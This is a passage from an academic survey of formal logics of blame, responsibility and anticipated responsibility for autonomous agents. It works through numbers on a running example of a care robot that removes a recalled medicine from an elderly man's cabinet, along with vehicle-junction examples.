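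An event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. In the 11–0 election, five other people must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is decisive, so the degree is 1. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

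Responsibility depends only on the facts. The *degree of blame* adds what the agent believed before acting:

blame = the sum, over all situations s that the agent considered possible, of Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s).

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and each knows that exactly one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. If the man with the live bullet had been wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of blame would be 0, although he alone killed the prisoner.

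The judge also has to know what caused the harm. Khan and Lespérance describe a robot that drops a block, makes it fragile by cooling it rapidly, then picks it up and drops it again, after which the block is broken. If the block was sturdy at the start, the second drop broke it, and the cooling is part of the cause. If it was already fragile, the first drop broke it. An agent that knows every action in the sequence, but not whether the block was fragile at the start, does not know the cause. Similarly, if Otto fell ill, he might know that he took the medicine for weeks and that the robot then removed it, but not which of these made him ill.

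Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Because the definitions omit alternative actions, the measure cannot cover condition (3).

### The medicine in numbers

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the agent did with what it could have done. Let a be the action, a′ an alternative and φ the bad outcome. They first work out how much more likely the action made the outcome:

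δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action to the agent, which can include effort, time or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it determines how much cost can reduce blame. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative action.

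The discount is for cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. By doing nothing, he raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. If the cost of dying is close to N, his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0.

In Otto's case, let φ be "Otto's health gets worse", and suppose the robot can only remove the packet or leave it. The figures below are invented. There is a 0.1 probability that his health will get worse whatever the robot does. Taking an unsafe medicine raises this to 0.4, and going without a good one raises it to 0.6. Leaving the packet costs the robot 2 units more than removing it, because it would have to supervise his doses. N is 10.

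| Beliefs used | Pr(worse) if it removes the packet | Pr(worse) if it leaves the packet | δ | Degree of blameworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's own (medicine unsafe) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Those Otto attributes to it (medicine good) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

By its own beliefs, the robot made the harm less likely, so it deserves no blame. By the beliefs that Otto attributes to it, removing the packet raised the probability of harm by 0.5. The discount for cost is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, so the degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The action and the formula are the same in both rows. A robot that used only its own beliefs would correctly conclude that it was blameless but fail to foresee that Otto would blame it. The robot can tell from the nested formula B_Otto B_robot good that it should use the second row.

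Suppose Otto thinks it equally likely that the robot knew the medicine was unsafe and that the robot thought it was good. The average of the two degrees of blame is 0.20. Suppose instead he thinks the robot itself was undecided and gave each possibility a probability of one half. The probability of harm is then 0.35 if the robot removes the packet and 0.25 if it leaves it, a difference of 0.1, and the blame is only 0.08. The robot therefore has to represent whose uncertainty it is, which it cannot do with a single probability that the medicine is good.

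The choice of N is a weak point because it sets the size of the discount, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call somewhat subjective. The robot would have to guess how far Otto accepts inconvenience as an excuse. With N = 4, the blame he assigns falls to 0.25, and with N = 100 it rises to 0.49.

Since the formula measures blame for one outcome at a time, it can also represent the complaint that the robot should have explained itself. Let the outcome be "Otto loses his medicine without an explanation". The probability of this outcome is 1 if the robot removes the packet silently and 0 if it explains first. If explaining has an extra cost of 1, the silent robot's degree of blameworthiness for this outcome is 0.9. Nora, who knows that the robot had read the notice, could blame it to degree 0.9 for not explaining and to degree 0 for endangering Otto's health.

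The formula does not take intention into account. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a person who does this is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though it was only a side effect of saving the five. They define intention separately, roughly as follows. An agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The care robot would have left the packet alone if removing it did nothing to keep Otto off unsafe medicine, so it intended to protect him. Otto cannot attribute this intention to the robot because he thinks it believed the medicine was good, so he has to explain the removal by some other goal, which may well be worse.

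### Knowing how to prevent the harm

The formula counts any action that would have lowered the probability of harm as an alternative the agent had. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argue that an agent is to blame only if it had an alternative and knew which action would prevent the outcome.

In their example, a self-driving truck loses its brakes as it approaches an intersection where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights. She knows that either slowing down or speeding up will prevent a collision, but she doesn't know which of the two will work because she cannot tell the truck's speed. She slows down, and they collide. She could have prevented the collision by speeding up, but Naumov and Tao do not blame her for it. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would have known to speed up, so it would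 be to blame if it slowed down.

They write B_C φ for "the group of agents C is blamable for φ". (This B means blame, not belief.) For a single agent, it is true if:

- φ is true; and
- the agent had some action that would have prevented φ in every initial state it could not distinguish from the actual one.

Naumov and Tao do not require the agent to foresee the harm, or even to learn of it afterwards. The car at the fork swerved and killed two people it did not know about. Going straight would have killed one person whether or not the fork was empty, so the car knew a way to ensure that no more than one person died. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, it is therefore blamable for "two people died" but not for "someone died", because it had no action that would certainly have prevented any death. This result is fairly sensible, and it does not require the bystander to think the car saw anyone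 on the fork.

The definition works less well for the medicine. Even if the medicine is good, leaving it in the cabinet carries a 0.1 probability that Otto's health will get worse. The robot had no certain way to prevent this, so it is not blameworthy for his decline under Naumov and Tao's definition, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gave a degree of blame of 0.40. Few medical harms can be prevented with certainty, so too many of them would be excused under an all-or-nothing test.

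One of Naumov and Tao's axioms bears directly on anticipation. They call it Knowledge of Fairness:

B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ).

If an agent is blamable for an outcome, it knew before acting that it would be blamable if the outcome occurred, because the test for blame has the same result in all initial states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent that reasons perfectly can therefore never be surprised by this kind of blame. Otto's blame can still surprise the robot, because it depends on what he thinks the robot knew. To predict it, the robot has to apply the test in the worlds that Otto considers possible.

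### Grades of guilty mind

Criminal law has long graded offenders by their state of mind, or *mens rea* ("guilty mind"). *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) starts from the five grades used in American law, listed here from most to least culpable. The right-hand column adapts them to a care robot that takes away medicine Otto really does need.

| Grade | The agent's state of mind | The care robot |
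| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposely | Aims at the harm | It wants Otto to fall ill |
| Knowingly | Is certain that the harm will follow | It knows he needs the medicine, but wants the shelf space |
| Recklessly | Is aware of the risk and goes ahead | It suspects that the recall covers a different batch |
| Negligently | Is unaware, but a reasonable person would have been aware | It never thinks to compare batch numbers |
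| Strict liability | Makes no difference | It did everything it reasonably could |

Broersen connects each grade to the excuses it allows. An agent accused of acting purposely can reply that it meant no harm. If the rule forbids acting knowingly, only ignorance is an excuse. If it forbids recklessness, being unsure is not an excuse, and under strict liability nothing about the agent's state of mind is. A robot that knows which standard a judge holds could use these distinctions to work out which facts about its own beliefs are worth explaining.

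To formalise every grade except the first, Broersen uses *stit logic*, named after the phrase "sees to it that". Its models are trees of possible histories that branch at moments of choice. The formula [α]φ means that agent α sees to it that φ, and is true if φ holds in every history that α's choice leaves open. In Broersen's version, actions take effect at the next moment. Adding a knowledge operator gives K_α[α]φ, which means α *knowingly* sees to it that φ. Otto and Nora agree that the robot saw to it that the cabinet was empty, but disagree about whether it knowingly deprived him of medicine he needed.

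Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, add an operator for intention and define four degrees of blameworthiness. Suppose that an agent ought to have brought about φ, and φ is false. Its degree of blame is:

- lowest, if it neither knowingly nor intentionally refrained from bringing about φ;
- low, if it refrained intentionally but not knowingly;
- middle, if it refrained knowingly but not intentionally;
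- highest, if it refrained both knowingly and intentionally.

Knowledge therefore matters more than intention in this ranking. The four degrees are coarser than a number between 0 and 1, but they show why the agent deserves blame. A score of 0.40 could describe a robot that knowingly took a moderate risk or one that should have noticed a larger risk. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) develops the approach into a fuller theory, with formulas for many modes of responsibility built from agency, knowledge, intention and obligation.

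In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) distinguish what an agent ought to do given the facts, given what it knows, and given what it believes. Given its beliefs, an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value according to the probabilities it assigns.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen illustrate the difference with an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The drug is deadly unless the patient's stomach has been empty for at least eight hours. His chart wrongly shows that it has, although he ate an hour before he was admitted. She gives him the drug and he dies. She did what she ought to have done given her beliefs, but not given the facts. They hold that she caused the death but should not be held culpable, because her false belief was justified. The example leaves open how to judge someone whose belief is not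 justified.

### What the robot should have found out

Suppose the recall covers only some batches, and Otto's packet is not from one of them. The robot read the notice but did not compare the batch numbers. It sincerely believed the medicine was unsafe, so the formula gives the robot a blameworthiness of 0. If it had checked, it would have known the medicine was safe, and the formula gives 0.40 when applied to that knowledge. The judge has to decide whether to use the beliefs the robot had or the ones it would have had after checking.

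The formal theories leave this decision to whoever applies them. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor actually believed when treating the patient, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known this and measured the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree of blame is high. One could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, which probably give more weight to the drug as the cause. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

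*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) similarly distinguishes, in stit logic, what an agent knows before choosing, at the moment of choice and after the outcome. It treats knowing how to do something as a further kind of knowledge. Otto will judge the action after the outcome, so the robot should anticipate that he may use information it did not have when it acted.

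Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are more willing to say which probabilities should determine blame. They reject the driver's own probability of an accident as the basis for blaming someone who drives after several beers, even if the driver sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely. For a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings, they would use the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading them.

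One could try to avoid this by treating the check as one of the robot's options, as sensing left was for the car at the fork. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the recall does not cover Otto's packet. If it removes the packet without checking, the probability that his health gets worse is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.125. If it checks first and then takes the better action, the probability is 0.1. Its blameworthiness for not checking is therefore at most 0.025, and less once we subtract for the cost of the check.

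This is attractive because blame grows with the risk the agent knew it was taking. But it works only for agents that suspect they might be wrong. The lazy doctor was sure the drug was harmless, so by his own beliefs, reading the warnings would have changed nothing, and his blameworthiness for not reading them is 0. An overconfident robot would escape blame in the same way. We need a standard from outside the agent's beliefs to say that its certainty was unjustified.

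Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, take that standard from the agent's obligations. They write G(a) for "action a is good", which is true if every best way for events to continue includes a. An agent i is obliged to do a only if it knows that a is good, so they write the obligation as K_i G(a). In their example, Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She does not know he is ill, so she has no obligation to treat him. When Sam's daughter tells her, K_Uma G(treat) becomes true and she becomes obliged to treat him. Grossi and colleagues (2021) later used a version of this case to motivate a logic of how new information changes obligations.

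Uma's ignorance excuses her because nobody expects doctors to monitor their neighbours. Pacuit and colleagues contrast her with a hospital where a patient is having a heart attack. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, since it is obliged to know its patients' condition at all times. Their formal system does not cover this obligation, but they describe it as a duty to set up procedures which guarantee that K_i G(treat) is true for the right person whenever a patient needs treatment.

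Their system does cover a duty to inform others. Uma is about to give a patient a drug that she justifiably believes is best, but a nurse, Rebecca, knows that the patient is allergic to it. Uma has a *default obligation* to give the drug, an obligation based on justified belief that new information can cancel. Rebecca knows that Uma has this belief, and because of this nested knowledge she is obliged to tell Uma about the allergy. The care robot is in much the same position, since it knows that Otto believes he should take his medicine and knows a reason why he should not. Removing the packet keeps him safe but does not fulfil the duty to tell him.

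The system is less convincing when several agents could act. A man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning is obliged to help. According to Pacuit and colleagues, he would have no default obligation if fifty people were there, because in some of the best outcomes someone else saves the boy. By this reasoning, the robot and Nora could each read the recall notice and leave the matter to the other without violating any obligation, a conclusion Otto is unlikely to accept.

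The contrast between Uma and the hospital suggests that the judge should use what the agent actually believed, unless finding out the facts was part of the agent's job. In that case, the judge should use what the agent would have believed had it done the job properly. A care robot that handles medicines is more like the hospital than like Uma. Its designers can have it compare batch numbers every time with almost no extra work, so Otto and Nora could fairly blame it for missing a check.

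To predict the judgement, though, the robot has to use whatever beliefs the judge will use, fair or not. Before it touches the packet, it can calculate its blameworthiness both from what it believes and from what each check it has skipped might reveal. If Otto's blame would be 0 on the first calculation and 0.40 on the second, it should check the batch number before doing anything else.

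## Working out responsibility before acting

Most theories of responsibility start from a past outcome and work back to whoever brought it about. A robot choosing a plan does not yet know the outcome, and often does not know what the people around it will do. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) turn the question of who is responsible into a test that an agent can apply to a plan in advance, which they call *responsibility anticipation*.

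### Plans, starting states and outcomes

A *planning domain* in the model consists of an action theory, an actual starting state and, for each agent, a set of starting states that the agent cannot rule out. This set corresponds to the agent's column in the table of possible worlds. The action theory lists the conditions under which each action makes a fact true or false, and these conditions can include what other agents do at the same time.

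A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and a joint plan gives one sequence to each agent. From a given starting state, a joint plan produces exactly one *history* of states and actions. Every agent knows the action theory, so it knows what the others can do. It doesn't know which actions they will choose, so it treats all their plans as possible.

Outcomes are formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a history. Its basic operators are X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). From U we can define F ("at some point") and G ("always"). For example, G ¬dose is true if Otto never takes another dose, and F replaced is true if he eventually gets a replacement.

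### Three men and a car

Parker and colleagues define three kinds of causal responsibility for an outcome ω:

| Kind | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Active | The agent's actions guarantee ω whatever the others do, and some joint plan would have avoided ω. |
| Passive | ω happens, and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else did the same as before. |
| Contributive | ω happens, and the agent belongs to a group whose actions guarantee ω but would not do so without the agent's part. |

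If the care robot destroys Otto's only packet, he cannot take a dose whatever he and Nora do, so the robot is actively responsible for his not taking one. If it leaves an unsafe packet in the cabinet and Otto takes a dose, the robot is only passively responsible, because Otto could have skipped the dose but the robot could have prevented it by removing the packet. Under the second half of the active condition, agents are not responsible for inevitable events, such as the sun rising.

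Now suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and two would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because he could not have moved the car alone. No man is passively responsible either, because the car would have gone over without him. But any two of them guarantee the fall and either of those two alone does not, so all three are contributively responsible. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 for each man.)

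If an avoidable outcome happens, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The whole group's actions together guarantee the outcome, but the outcome is avoidable when nobody's actions are fixed. So if we start with everyone's actions fixed and release the agents one at a time, the guarantee must fail when we release some particular agent, and that agent is contributively responsible.

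### What the agent knew, and what it can foresee

None of this depends on what the agent knew, so Parker and colleagues add *agentive* responsibility, which requires the agent to know that its actions would, or in some cases might, contribute to the outcome. For active responsibility, this means the agent's actions must guarantee ω from every starting state it cannot rule out. Suppose the robot destroys the packet without knowing whether the recall covers that batch, and the medicine turns out to be good. The robot is actively responsible for depriving Otto of good medicine, but not agentively, because for all it knew the medicine was bad. Agentive responsibility is close to what Broersen's logic expresses with "knowingly".

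For the passive and contributive kinds, the agent need only have considered ω possible. This condition is always met, because agents in the model never rule out the actual starting state and so always considered possible whatever in fact happened. Parker and colleagues would prefer to require that ω was reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but the model has no probabilities. They also decline to define moral responsibility, because they consider it extremely complex and say that philosophers disagree widely about its criteria. They consider agentive responsibility necessary for it but not sufficient.

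An agent *anticipates* a given kind of responsibility if its plan could lead to it. It is enough that the agent would be responsible in one starting state it cannot rule out, given one way the other agents could act.

A man deciding whether to push the car has to consider that one of the others might let go, which would make his own push decisive. He therefore anticipates passive responsibility, even though he will bear none if all three push. By the same argument, whenever an agent anticipates contributive responsibility under a plan, it also anticipates passive responsibility. When choosing a plan, it can therefore check for the passive kind and ignore the contributive kind.

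### Two vehicles at a junction

In the main example from Parker and colleagues, vehicle 1 approaches a junction. Vehicle 2 is nearby and hasn't crossed yet, but vehicle 1 knows only that it is nearby. At each step, a vehicle can move or wait. If both move when neither has crossed, they collide and can't move again. Otherwise, a vehicle that moves gets across.

If both vehicles move at once and collide, vehicle 1 is passively responsible for the collision, since it could have waited for one step and then crossed. It is not actively responsible, because vehicle 2 could also have waited. If both instead wait for two steps, vehicle 1 is actively responsible for its failure to cross. It is also agentively responsible, since waiting guarantees this failure wherever vehicle 2 started.

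Before setting off, vehicle 1 has to consider everything that vehicle 2 might do. Applying the definitions to its two-step plans gives:

| Vehicle 1's plan | Could it be passively responsible for a collision? | Could it be responsible for not crossing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move at once | Yes, if vehicle 2 has not crossed and also moves at once | Yes, passively, in the same case |
| Wait, then move | Yes, if vehicle 2 has not crossed and also waits, then moves | Yes, passively, in the same case |
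| Wait for both steps | No | Yes, and it knows this in advance |

Waiting for one step before crossing fails the test because vehicle 2 might do the same. The only plan that avoids anticipated responsibility for a collision is never to cross. A human driver would wait, see what the other car did and then decide, but a fixed sequence of actions does not allow this.

### What the test guarantees

Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan that avoids anticipated agentive active responsibility for a given outcome. If the outcome is avoidable from some starting state that the agent considers possible, the agent can adopt its own part of a joint plan that avoids it, and that part does not guarantee the outcome. If the outcome is inevitable, nobody is responsible for it. Parker and colleagues suggest that designers could use this result to verify that a robot will never be responsible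 in this way for violating some value.

This is a weak guarantee. Moving immediately at the junction passes the test because vehicle 2 might stay where it is. A robot could also take almost any risk with Otto's health and still pass, as long as the harm was not certain.

Avoiding anticipated *passive* responsibility is much more demanding. If an agent has a plan that guarantees a goal, the plans that avoid passive responsibility for missing it are exactly the ones that guarantee it. Avoiding this responsibility can also help agents reach a shared goal that none of them can guarantee alone. If every agent chooses a plan that avoids anticipated passive responsibility for missing the goal, they reach it whenever some joint plan could, without needing to communicate.

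Suppose for contradiction that the agents miss a goal they could have reached. Then some agent is contributively responsible for missing it, so that agent's plan anticipated contributive responsibility and therefore passive responsibility too. This contradicts the assumption that no agent's plan anticipated passive responsibility.

For example, suppose Otto is safe tonight only if the robot removes the old packet and Nora brings a new one. If the robot removes the packet and Otto is still unsafe, that is because of Nora, and the robot could not have changed it. If the robot leaves the packet and Nora brings the new one, the robot is responsible for the failure. The robot should therefore remove the packet. By the same reasoning, Nora should bring the new one, and they succeed without communicating.

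The test also handles a case that was awkward for Pacuit and colleagues, where the robot and Nora have both read the notice and either could remove the packet. If the robot leaves the packet to Nora, it anticipates passive responsibility, because she might leave it to the robot.

However, some goals leave the agents with no plan that passes the test. Suppose the two vehicles share the goal of both crossing safely within two steps. Each has to move when the other waits, and neither knows when that will be, so each vehicle anticipates passive responsibility whatever plan it chooses. The guarantee also fails if even one agent ignores the test, as Otto and Nora probably would.

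### The cost of checking a plan

Deciding whether a plan anticipates passive responsibility is NP-complete. A robot can reject a plan if it finds one bad case, which consists of a starting state, some behaviour by the other agents and an alternative plan that would have prevented the harm. Checking a proposed bad case is quick, but finding one may mean searching through exponentially many combinations. Ordinary planning for a single agent is also NP-complete if the plans are not too long, so the test is no harder in this sense than the planning a robot already does. To approve a plan, however, the robot must rule out every bad case.

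Parker and colleagues outline how to run the test on existing planning software. The programmer duplicates every object, so that two copies of the world run side by side, and requires the other agents to act identically in both. The robot follows its plan in one copy, and the software searches for a case where the harm happens in that copy but not in the other. If it finds one, the plan fails the test. The researchers left a full implementation to future work, so the outline gives no evidence of how the test performs on a robot.

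### Excuses

Passive responsibility is judged with hindsight. In Naumov and Tao's truck example, the driver who slowed down is passively responsible for the collision because speeding up would have prevented it, even though she could not have known that.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower notion, *inexcusable* passive responsibility. The agent must have had an alternative that would have prevented the harm this time and also prevents it in every case where the agent's actual choice does. If we treat the truck's speed as variable, the driver has an excuse, because at another speed only slowing down would have worked.

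They also replace fixed plans with *strategies*, which can depend on what happens along the way. A care robot's strategy could be to read the batch number and remove the packet only if the recall covers that batch.

A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. Since best-effort strategies always exist, an agent can avoid this kind of responsibility. In their example, a robot must make sure a plant gets water exactly once in a day, and it might rain. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets too much water. If the robot never waters it and no rain falls, the plant gets none. The robot could have prevented either failure, but it has an excuse because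 both strategies are best-effort.

The extra flexibility takes a lot of computation. Checking whether a strategy is best-effort and constructing such a strategy are both 2EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formulas for the outcome and the environment. A home robot would have to keep these formulas very small or settle for an approximation.

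### Several values and degrees of responsibility

A robot usually has more than one value to respect. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank an agent's values and compare plans on the most important ones first, using lower-ranked values only to break ties. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) combine this kind of ranking with responsibility anticipation.

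In the example, a robot called Anna cleans a shopping centre, where a customer may get in the way. Suppose Anna does nothing when she could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both. She could have prevented either failure, so applying the single-value test twice makes her responsible for both. The result would be the same if she had been able to do both jobs, which seems unfair. The 2024 definition compares what happened with one alternative at a time, so Anna is responsible for the plants or for the bins, but not for both together.

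Parker and colleagues compare strategies by the worst responsibility each could lead to. They prove that minimising passive responsibility in this way is the same as minimising worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did. This regret is a list of values instead of a number, so a robot could use it to explain its choice. It might say that either strategy could needlessly leave the plants dry, but that this one at least gets the bins emptied. They concede that a strategy with a worse worst case could do much better overall, but they can't say when, because their model doesn't include how likely the others are to take each action.

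Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add probabilities and degrees. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction. If vehicle 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and for vehicle 2 the figure is 0.6. They collide if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib hold some of the vehicles to this choice and let the rest do their best to avoid a collision:

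| Vehicles held to not braking | Probability of a collision |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Vehicle 1's choice not to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the probability of a collision if vehicle 2 tries to stop, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it does not. The average, 0.64, is vehicle 1's degree of responsibility. The same calculation gives 0.24 for vehicle 2. Together they make up 0.88, the part of the risk that the vehicles could have avoided. This way of dividing a total is called the *Shapley value*. Vehicle 1 gets the larger share because its better brakes gave it more power to prevent the collision.

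An agent can then subtract its degree of responsibility, multiplied by a weight λ, from its expected payoff. If vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 still does not, vehicle 1's responsibility falls from 0.64 to 0. With λ = 10, this raises vehicle 1's payoff by 6.4 units, on top of the benefit of making a crash less likely. The designer chooses λ, much like the cost parameter N in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalise moral responsibility either.

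### Whose starting states?

None of these models yet includes intention or a judge with its own beliefs. Each determines responsibility from the facts, the available options and sometimes the agent's own knowledge. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds that a natural definition of responsibility when agents have incomplete information gives the wrong result for agents that forget what they knew earlier, although it seems to work for agents with perfect memory.

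*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines a second-order kind of blame for a group that knew how *another* group could have prevented the harm. The robot could be blamed in this way if it left the unsafe packet in the cabinet and said nothing, because it knew that Otto could protect himself by not taking the medicine. The definition still depends on what the robot knew, not on what Otto thinks it knew.

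In the original story, the robot has read the notice, so it considers only one starting state possible, the one in which the medicine is unsafe. Let ω be "Otto goes without good medicine". Removing the packet cannot lead to ω from that state, so the robot anticipates no responsibility for ω and does not foresee Otto's anger.

The robot could predict Otto's anger by running the same test from the states that Otto thinks the robot considered possible. The only such state is one where the medicine is good. If nobody can bring a replacement in time, removing the packet from that state guarantees ω, and leaving it would have avoided ω. The test now returns agentive active responsibility, so from Otto's point of view, the robot knowingly took away medicine he needed.

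Parker and colleagues do not take this step, but it needs no new definitions, only the nested beliefs that dynamic epistemic logic can provide. The robot would also have to know which outcomes Otto objects to, since he might mind a machine going through his cabinet more than losing his medicine.

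## The values and principles the judge applies

Even if Otto learned everything the robot knew, he might still disapprove because it opened his cabinet without asking. A robot that assumed he cared only about his safety would wrongly predict his approval. The robot has to know the standard he judges by, as well as his beliefs, to get condition (4) of the schema right.

### From beliefs to a judgement

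*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents an architecture for agents that judge themselves and each other. The architecture separates a *theory of the good*, which rates actions as moral or immoral, from a *theory of the right*, which decides what is acceptable when morals, desires and abilities conflict. For instance, someone may think stealing is immoral but still find it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple.

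An agent reaches a judgement in five steps:

1. It forms beliefs about the situation and has desires about it.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It rates actions using moral values and moral rules. Each value comes with the actions that support it, so giving to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule rates an action or a value in a given situation, as in "killing a human is immoral".
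4. It applies several ethical principles to each action. A principle considers whether the action is possible, desired and moral, and returns "right" or "wrong".
5. It compares the results using its order of preference among the principles. Lower-ranked principles only break ties.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case that Benjamin Constant used against Kant's ethics. Someone is hiding in B's house from a killer, who asks B where the victim is and threatens to kill B if B doesn't cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and wants no trouble with the killer.

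| B's action | Do what some moral rule or desire favours | Avoid what any moral rule forbids | Doctrine of double effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | right | wrong | right |
| Lie | right | wrong | wrong |
| Refuse to answer | right | right | right |

B refuses to answer because refusing satisfies all three principles. B ranks double effect (explained below) first and avoiding forbidden acts second, but any other order would lead to the same choice. Telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying does and one more, so if B could not refuse, B would tell the killer the truth under any order, which is the conclusion Constant wanted to avoid.

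### Robin Hood judges Little John

The order does matter in the program Cointe and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the architecture. Its characters can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and he thinks being generous to the poor is moral.

Robin Hood ranks six principles. His most preferred principle requires an action to be possible, moral and desired, but no action satisfies it. The second requires an action to be possible, moral and not undesired. Only giving to Paul satisfies it, so he should give to Paul. The third requires an action to be possible, desired and not immoral. If he ranked the third above the second, he should instead steal from Prince John, steal from Peter or court Marian, even with the same beliefs, desires and moral rules.

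Little John then gives money to Peter. Robin Hood can judge him in three ways, depending on how much he knows about him:

| Kind of judgement | What Robin Hood uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | Only his own beliefs, desires and ethics | Unethical, because he thinks Peter is rich |
| Partially informed | Little John's beliefs, with his own ethics | Ethical, because Little John thinks Peter is poor and Paul is rich |
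| Fully informed | All of Little John's beliefs, desires and ethics | Shows whether Little John followed his own ethics |

An agent may also have only partial information about the other agent's values or principles. For example, a patient might judge a doctor by the medical profession's code even if the patient's own moral rules differ.

The story is a demonstration of the program, so it isn't evidence that people judge this way. It does show that a verdict can reverse when only the beliefs change. The care robot can therefore check whether an explanation would help by simulating Otto's judgement twice, first with his present beliefs and then with the beliefs he would have after hearing about the recall and the notice. If he disapproves both times, his standards differ from the robot's, and more facts are unlikely to change his mind.

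Cointe and colleagues mention that an agent could use another's principles to estimate how the other would judge it. The robot would use Otto's values and principles in place of its own. It would also need to know which kind of judgement he makes. If he judges blindly, he uses his own beliefs about the medicine. If he puts himself in the robot's place, he uses the beliefs he attributes to it, which may be false. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents learn each other's beliefs and ethics, so the robot would have to get the attributed beliefs from a model like the ones in the earlier sections.

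### From verdicts to trust

A judge can use its verdicts on another agent's actions to decide whether to trust that agent. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) describe this approach in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, and *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* also presents it. The judge gives each observed action a weight, which may depend on its consequences or on how long ago it happened. The other agent's score is the total weight of the actions the judge approves of, divided by the total weight of all the actions. In Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues' program, a score below 0.4 counts as "improper", one from 0.4 to 0.6 as "neutral" and one above 0.6 as "congruent". Agents can then delegate tasks to those they trust or share information with them.

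Suppose Otto approves of four of the robot's actions and disapproves of a fifth, taking the packet. If all five have equal weight, the robot's score is 4/5 = 0.8, and Otto still trusts it. If taking the packet weighs as much as ten ordinary actions, the score is 4/14, or about 0.29, and Otto no longer trusts it.

Boissier and colleagues tested the method in a simulated financial market, where agents judged one another's trades by values such as promoting renewable energy. Three groups of agents had different values, and other agents traded at random. Agents with the same ethics had similar scores, as expected. But some of the random traders could trade only certain assets. Their scores stayed at 0 if they had no opportunity to do anything the judge considered moral, or at 1 if they had no opportunity to do anything it considered immoral. A trader with no acceptable option therefore got the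 lowest possible score, although a person who accepts condition (3) would excuse it.

The method also ignores intentions, and a low score does not show whether the two agents disagree about facts, values or principles.

### The doctrine of double effect

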